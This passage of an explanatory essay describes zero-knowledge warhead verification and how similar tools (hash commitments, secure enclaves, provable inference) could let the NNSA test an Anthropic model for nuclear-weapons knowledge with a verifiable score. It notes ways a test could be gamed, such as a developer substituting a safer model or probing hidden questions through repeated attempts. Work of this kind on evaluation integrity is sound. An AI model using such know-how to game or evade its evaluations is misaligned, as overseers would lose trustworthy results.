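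The protocol compares each object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses radiographic film and works like a medical X-ray. The numbers in these steps are invented.

1. The host country privately works out what image the template would make if radiation passed through it. One point on the film might receive 300 units and another 120.
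2. The host prepares two films that already carry the inverse of that image, and seals them in boxes. The first point gets 700 units and the second 880, so that the template's own image would bring both to 1,000.
3. The inspector chooses at random which box goes with the template and which with the object under inspection.
4. The two sides pass radiation through both objects, which adds each object's image to the film behind it.
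5. The inspector looks at the films. If the objects match, every point on both films has reached 1,000 and the films are an even grey. If they differ, a pattern appears.

An even grey film shows the inspector that the objects match without revealing anything about their shape. The random choice in step 3 guards against cheating. A dishonest host could prepare one film to suit the template and another to suit a fake, but half the time the inspector would pair each film with the wrong object and a pattern would appear. After ten rounds with fresh films, the host's chance of escaping detection would be one in 1,024.

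Random variation could still leak information, because the radiation reaching each point fluctuates by an amount that depends on how much gets through. A patient inspector could use these differences to reconstruct the image. To prevent this, the host adds the same kind of random variation to the preloaded image, so that the total is equally noisy everywhere. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated the comparison with neutrons, using detectors without electronics because either side might have rigged electronic ones.

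The protocol does not establish that the template is a real warhead. If the template were a fake, every identical fake would match it. One remedy is for inspectors to choose the template from the warheads on active-duty missiles, since a country that relies on those missiles is unlikely to arm them with dummies.

### A hidden test with a provable score

Similar methods can protect digital information. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a working prototype that would let treaty partners check each other's warhead records without disclosing sensitive operational data. In an AI test, the NNSA would want to keep its questions secret, and Anthropic would want to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The public would want proof that neither had tampered with the score.

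The NNSA would first commit to its questions, reference answers and grading rules. It would put them in a file, add random characters, and run the file through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. It would publish the code before the test. Changing a single word in the file would produce a different code, so a cleared auditor could tell if the agency dropped an awkward question afterwards. Nobody could work backwards from the code to the questions, and the random characters would stop an adversary from testing guesses against it. Anthropic would commit to its model in a similar way, so that it could not substitute a safer one.

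The questions must then be put to the model somewhere that neither side can spy on. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner and can produce a signed record of which program it ran. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a design for running models in this way, which Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security firm, published in June 2025. In this design, a security chip measures each stage of the computer's start-up, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are as expected. Anthropic called the design "just a sketch", and it was not specifically for nuclear tests.

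Enclaves are also weak against sophisticated physical attacks, which Nvidia excludes from the protection it promises for its H100 AI chip. A government that wanted US weapons secrets might well attempt such an attack. The DOE is therefore unlikely to allow classified questions on a company's ordinary machines, and the test would probably have to stay in a classified facility. An enclave there would mainly protect Anthropic's model from the government and provide the signed record.

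Finally, the public needs a score it can verify. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to a model and then prove mathematically that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the proofs multiply the computation by 70 to 95. That is far too much for everyday conversations but manageable for a test. If 300 questions normally took ten seconds each, the test would take 50 minutes without proofs and about 58 to 79 hours with them on the same machines.

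The score needs its own proof, in addition to the proof that the answers came from the right model. A program can mark multiple-choice answers, and a similar proof could cover that marking. When experts grade long answers, the proof would show only that the program added up their grades correctly.

Even an accurate score can leak information. A developer that could have its model tested repeatedly might teach it one new fact before each test and see whether the score rose, which would confirm that the fact mattered. The NNSA would have to limit the number of attempts and publish only a rounded score or a pass/fail result.

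These methods would prove that someone computed the score honestly, but they wouldn't show that the questions were good. The NNSA could commit to 300 easy questions about power stations, and the proof would be just as valid. A test set has no equivalent of a template taken from a missile on duty, though a positive control might come closest. This would be a model that the NNSA had trained on real weapons secrets inside a classified facility. If the agency could prove that this model scored much higher on the same committed questions, outsiders would know that the questions can detect dangerous knowledge, at least on the subjects they cover. But the control model would itself be dangerous to keep.

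### What the parties could publish now

A good deal of what the physicist wants to know is probably not secret. For each round of testing, Anthropic and the NNSA could publish:

- the number of prompts, and how many separate examples they came from;
- how many prompts were concerning and how many benign;
- the detection rate and false positive rate, with error ranges;
- the dates of the tests;
- the exact models, and whether the testers used versions trained to refuse;
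- whether any finding delayed a release, changed a safeguard or stopped a model from coming out.

With the first three items, she would no longer have to work out the size of the test from rounded percentages. From the dates and models, she could tell whether the red teaming continued after the events of 2026 and whether anyone has tested the Claude models that people use today. The last item may be the most useful, because one documented delay would show that the tests can affect a release. If the NNSA had tested a dozen models without ever affecting a release, that could mean either that the models were harmless or that Anthropic ignored the results.

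The government might reasonably object that a list of tested models also identifies the untested ones, which a weapon builder might then prefer. News that a finding had delayed a release would also suggest that the model contained dangerous information. The parties could reduce both risks by publishing once a year, after Anthropic had fixed any problem. A precise detection rate might also help an adversary, but Anthropic has already published one for the classifier.

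GAO's report is a useful model for this kind of disclosure. It named the four products and gave the tests' season, design and outcome, while withholding everything an attacker could use. These disclosures would not prove that the figures were true, but officials who publish specific figures take more of a risk than those who stay silent, because a later audit could show that the figures were wrong.

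| Method | What it would establish | What it might reveal | Whom the public must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared independent assessors | Whether the NNSA's grading is sound and, if they write their own requests, roughly how complete its list is | The size of any gap in the list; secrets, if an assessor leaks them | The assessors, and the DOE, which controls their access |
| Review by a second laboratory | Topics that one laboratory missed and the other noticed | Very little, because the reviewers already have access | Both laboratories, and the NNSA to act on the findings |
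| GAO audit | Whether a determined user can get past the safeguards of the public product | Restricted Data on a company's servers, if a chatbot answers correctly | GAO and the weapons scientists who grade the answers |
| Report with a classified annex | Whether the public summary matches the secret findings | That a serious finding exists | The cleared reviewer, and whoever chose the reviewer |
| Substitute tasks | Whether a model has skills similar to those a weapon builder needs | Which public skills matter most in weapon design | The NNSA, for the link between the two tests |
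| Rehearsal with invented secrets | How much coverage this way of writing a list tends to lose | Nothing classified | Nobody with clearance, but the result may not apply to the real list |
| Commitment, enclave and provable score | That the questions and the model stayed fixed and the score is correct | Individual facts, if a developer can take the test repeatedly | The authors of the questions, the graders and the chip maker |
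| Minimum disclosures | The size, date and precision of the tests, and whether they had any effect | Which models nobody has tested | Anthropic and the NNSA to report accurately |
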